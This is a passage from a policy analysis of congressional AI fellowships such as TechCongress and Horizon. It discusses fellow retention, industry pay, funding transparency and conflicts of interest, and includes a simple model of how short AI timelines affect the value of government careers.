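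Committees employ more specialists than members' offices do, and these specialists supply much of the technical knowledge that reaches those offices. According to Irwin, the party in power hires most of them. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, so they will soon fill most committee posts. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. That should increase the need for staff who understand AI.

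The change of majority will make the next retention rates hard to interpret. The nine TechCongress fellows whose 2026 assignments mention AI probably finish between October and December, shortly before the committees change hands. Democratic committees will then be hiring, while Republican committee staff who lose their jobs will compete with departing fellows for the remaining ones. The change should affect fellows in members' own offices less. Because there are only nine fellows, two extra hires would raise the retention rate by 22 percentage points, even if the programme had not improved.

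Fellowships might also reduce the demand for permanent staff. An office that can get a new AI specialist each year from TechCongress or Horizon, at no cost to its budget, has less reason to pay for one. AAAS is adding to the supply. Six of its 38 congressional fellows in 2025–26 belonged to an AI group, and Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) advertised a legislative AI cohort for the following year. The founders of the first fellowships hoped instead that offices would try a scientist for free and then start hiring scientists. This seems to happen sometimes, since 35 TechCongress fellows had joined congressional staffs by December 2025. To find out which effect is larger, a researcher could check whether offices that have had several fellows employ more or fewer technical staff than similar offices that have had none.

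Horizon's retention rate of over 90% includes jobs at think tanks, so it doesn't show that AI specialists stay in government. Until Horizon publishes a separate figure for government employment, the older programmes are the better guide, and results from most of them suggest that many fellows without a government job to move into will leave government.

### Going back to an AI company

About a quarter of AAAS fellows return to their previous field, many of them to universities. People who build AI systems would often return to a company instead. Founders Pledge reports that fewer than 1% of people with new AI doctorates enter government, and technology companies will want to hire former fellows too.

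A federal job can pay much less than a Horizon fellowship. The innovation fellows' GS-15 salary in January 2024 was 34% below the minimum for a senior fellow in Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship, and 14% below the minimum for a senior fellow in its main programme. Federal pay has probably risen a little since then, but many AI companies can offer more than Horizon does. But early-career TechCongress fellows, whose stipend is $78,000, could get a raise by taking a permanent government job.

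High outside pay probably lowers retention, but it could increase a fellowship's effect on how many people work in government. If technology companies hire nearly all the finalists who don't get the fellowship, few of those finalists will work in government, and even a low retention rate among fellows could be higher than the finalists' rate.

Another reason the AAAS share is a poor estimate for AI policy is that Horizon, unlike AAAS, selects people who intend to stay. TechCongress, where about a third of fellows return to industry, is a closer comparison for technologists.

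The public benefit of such a return is less clear in AI than in chemistry. Technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, so an adviser who left a company three years ago may not know how its current models work. An official could learn a lot by phoning a former colleague who is still building them. People who spend some years in industry and then come back, as Kaeli Yuen did at Veterans Affairs, would bring newer knowledge. These are good arguments for the network view.

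But AI rules would also govern the companies that employ these specialists. A former fellow might help an employer meet a new safety requirement or get it weakened. Companies could value the second skill more, especially if the fellow had seen the rule being written. Schacht's proposed cooling-off period applies to selling to the government, so it would not address this problem. A limit on lobbying the former host office would address it more directly. The view that returning can be a success therefore carries over to AI only for some jobs, and a career survey would need to record what former fellows do for their employers.

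### Influence and who pays for it

The finding that evidence of fellows' influence rests on self-report carries over fully. AI fellowships publish the same kinds of evidence as older programmes, mostly lists of assignments and accounts from fellows. Moran's case shows why better evidence is hard to get. In June 2026 he introduced a bill that would require leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and in July he co-sponsored another that would require them to remain able to shut down their models. He did both before hiring an AI fellow, so we can't simply credit the fellow if Moran introduces more AI bills in 2027.

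AI fellows may have more influence than the scientists in Akerlof and colleagues' study, because AI is a newer subject and more offices are probably still undecided about it. But that may be changing. According to Irwin, most Republican politicians are reluctant to discuss the risks of an industry so close to President Trump. As the parties settle their positions, fellows may spend more time finding support for positions their office already holds.

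Critics of Horizon believe that its fellows have influence, and object to who funds them. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon was concerned that this network was pushing policymakers to prioritise catastrophic risks from AI, which could crowd out other problems and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised the report for Fortune and named OpenAI and Anthropic among those companies.

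Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. A later *Washington Examiner* article, "Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence," repeats Stretton's criticism. In it, Horizon replies that the programme does not exist to pursue particular policy goals and that it does not screen applicants for ideology.

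Horizon now publishes a list of its fellows and what they have done, so Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert is hard to defend. Horizon's reply is also fair but incomplete. The host office directs each fellow's work, but a programme can get a narrow range of views without screening for them. Notices about the fellowship have appeared on LessWrong and effective altruism websites, whose users are more likely than most people to worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Universities have advertised it too, so the mix of applicants is uncertain. An anonymous survey of each class before it started would show whether fellows' opinions about AI differed much from those of other technologists.

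Stretton's rule would be hard to apply consistently. Scientific societies, many of whose members depend on federal research grants, pay for AAAS fellows in Congress. If a funder's interest disqualified a fellow, a physicist paid by a physics society could not work on the research budget, and almost no Horizon fellow could work on AI. A narrower rule could keep fellows away from decisions that affect a company in which their funder has a financial stake. To apply that rule, offices would need to know who the funders were, which makes Horizon's finances important.

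TechCongress accepts no corporate money and caps each funder's share of its budget at 20%. Horizon also refuses corporate and government funding, according to fundsforNGOs, but it has relied much more on a single source. Grantable, a website that compiles tax filings, lists an $11.8 million grant to Horizon in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. That was at least 97% of the grant money Grantable lists for Horizon that year. If the grant was for one year, Horizon would have needed a budget of about $59 million to stay within TechCongress's limit.

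It is unclear from the later filings whether this has changed. Most of the money listed for 2024 came from two charities that manage donor-advised funds, the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program ($3.4 million). Donors to such funds recommend where the money should go, but public records list only the charity. Horizon may have found new supporters, or the same people may have given through a different route. Horizon could answer much of the criticism by publishing the names of its largest donors and the share of its budget that each provides.

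A cap like TechCongress's would make Horizon less dependent on any one donor, but five foundations with the same priorities could still supply the whole budget. Horizon's critics and supporters both assume that its fellows change policy, but neither group has compared offices that hosted a fellow to similar offices that didn't.

### If the important decisions come soon

Some forecasters expect AI to match people at most intellectual work within a few years. If so, government decisions made before then could matter far more than later ones. Government careers usually develop more slowly. Charles Worthington took five years to go from innovation fellow to chief technology officer of Veterans Affairs. Ana Unruh Cohen was an AAAS fellow in 2001–02 and was running a House committee's staff in 2019. Someone who starts a fellowship in 2027 and becomes senior in the 2040s could be too late to influence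 the decisions that matter most.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the chance in any given year that governments make the decisive choices about AI. The chance that those choices are still open after *t* years is then:

chance still open = (1 − q)^t

| Chance of decisive choices each year (*q*) | Still open after 1 year | After 3 years | After 8 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
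| 5% | 95% | 86% | 66% | 46% |
| 15% | 85% | 61% | 27% | 9% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 6% | Under 1% |

For someone who puts *q* at 30%, influence that arrives in eight years is worth only about 6% as much as the same influence today. Schacht's finding that 17% of technologists were in government two jobs later would hardly count against a programme if its fellows had done useful work during their placements. A lasting effect like the one Linos and colleagues found would also add little, because most of the later years would come after the decisive choices.

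Short timelines would also favour choosing fellows who need little training and placing them in the offices that are about to make decisions. Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship is close to this design. Starting quickly matters a lot in a short placement, because a fellow who waits three months for a clearance loses a quarter of a one-year term unless the programme extends it.

People who expect slower change can reply that nobody knows *q*, the yearly chance that the decisive choices close. If someone thinks 5% and 30% are equally likely to be right, the chance that those choices are still open after eight years is the average of 66% and 6%, or 36%. Even a person who takes fast progress seriously should therefore give considerable weight to careers that last into the 2030s.

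Another objection is that the model gives no value to later influence. If governments pass major AI laws in 2028, agencies will spend years writing the detailed rules, enforcing them and correcting mistakes. Former fellows who joined in 2027 would by then have the experience to help. This objection seems right for ordinary regulation, but weaker if an early mistake can't be reversed.

It is also hard to rely on new fellows for quick results. Jeff Meisel felt that he had only just begun after a year at the Census Bureau, and Crosson and colleagues found no gain in effectiveness when House members simply employed more legislative aides. The former fellows best placed to affect a decision in 2027 may be those who started in 2018 and stayed. Past retention therefore matters even to people who expect AI to advance quickly, although they have less reason to pay for retention that will only help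 in the 2030s.

The disagreement matters most for junior fellows. An experienced engineer with a security clearance could be useful within weeks, so a funder might support that placement on either view. A recent graduate at a think tank will probably have little influence for several years, so funding that placement makes sense mainly if the important decisions are still years away.
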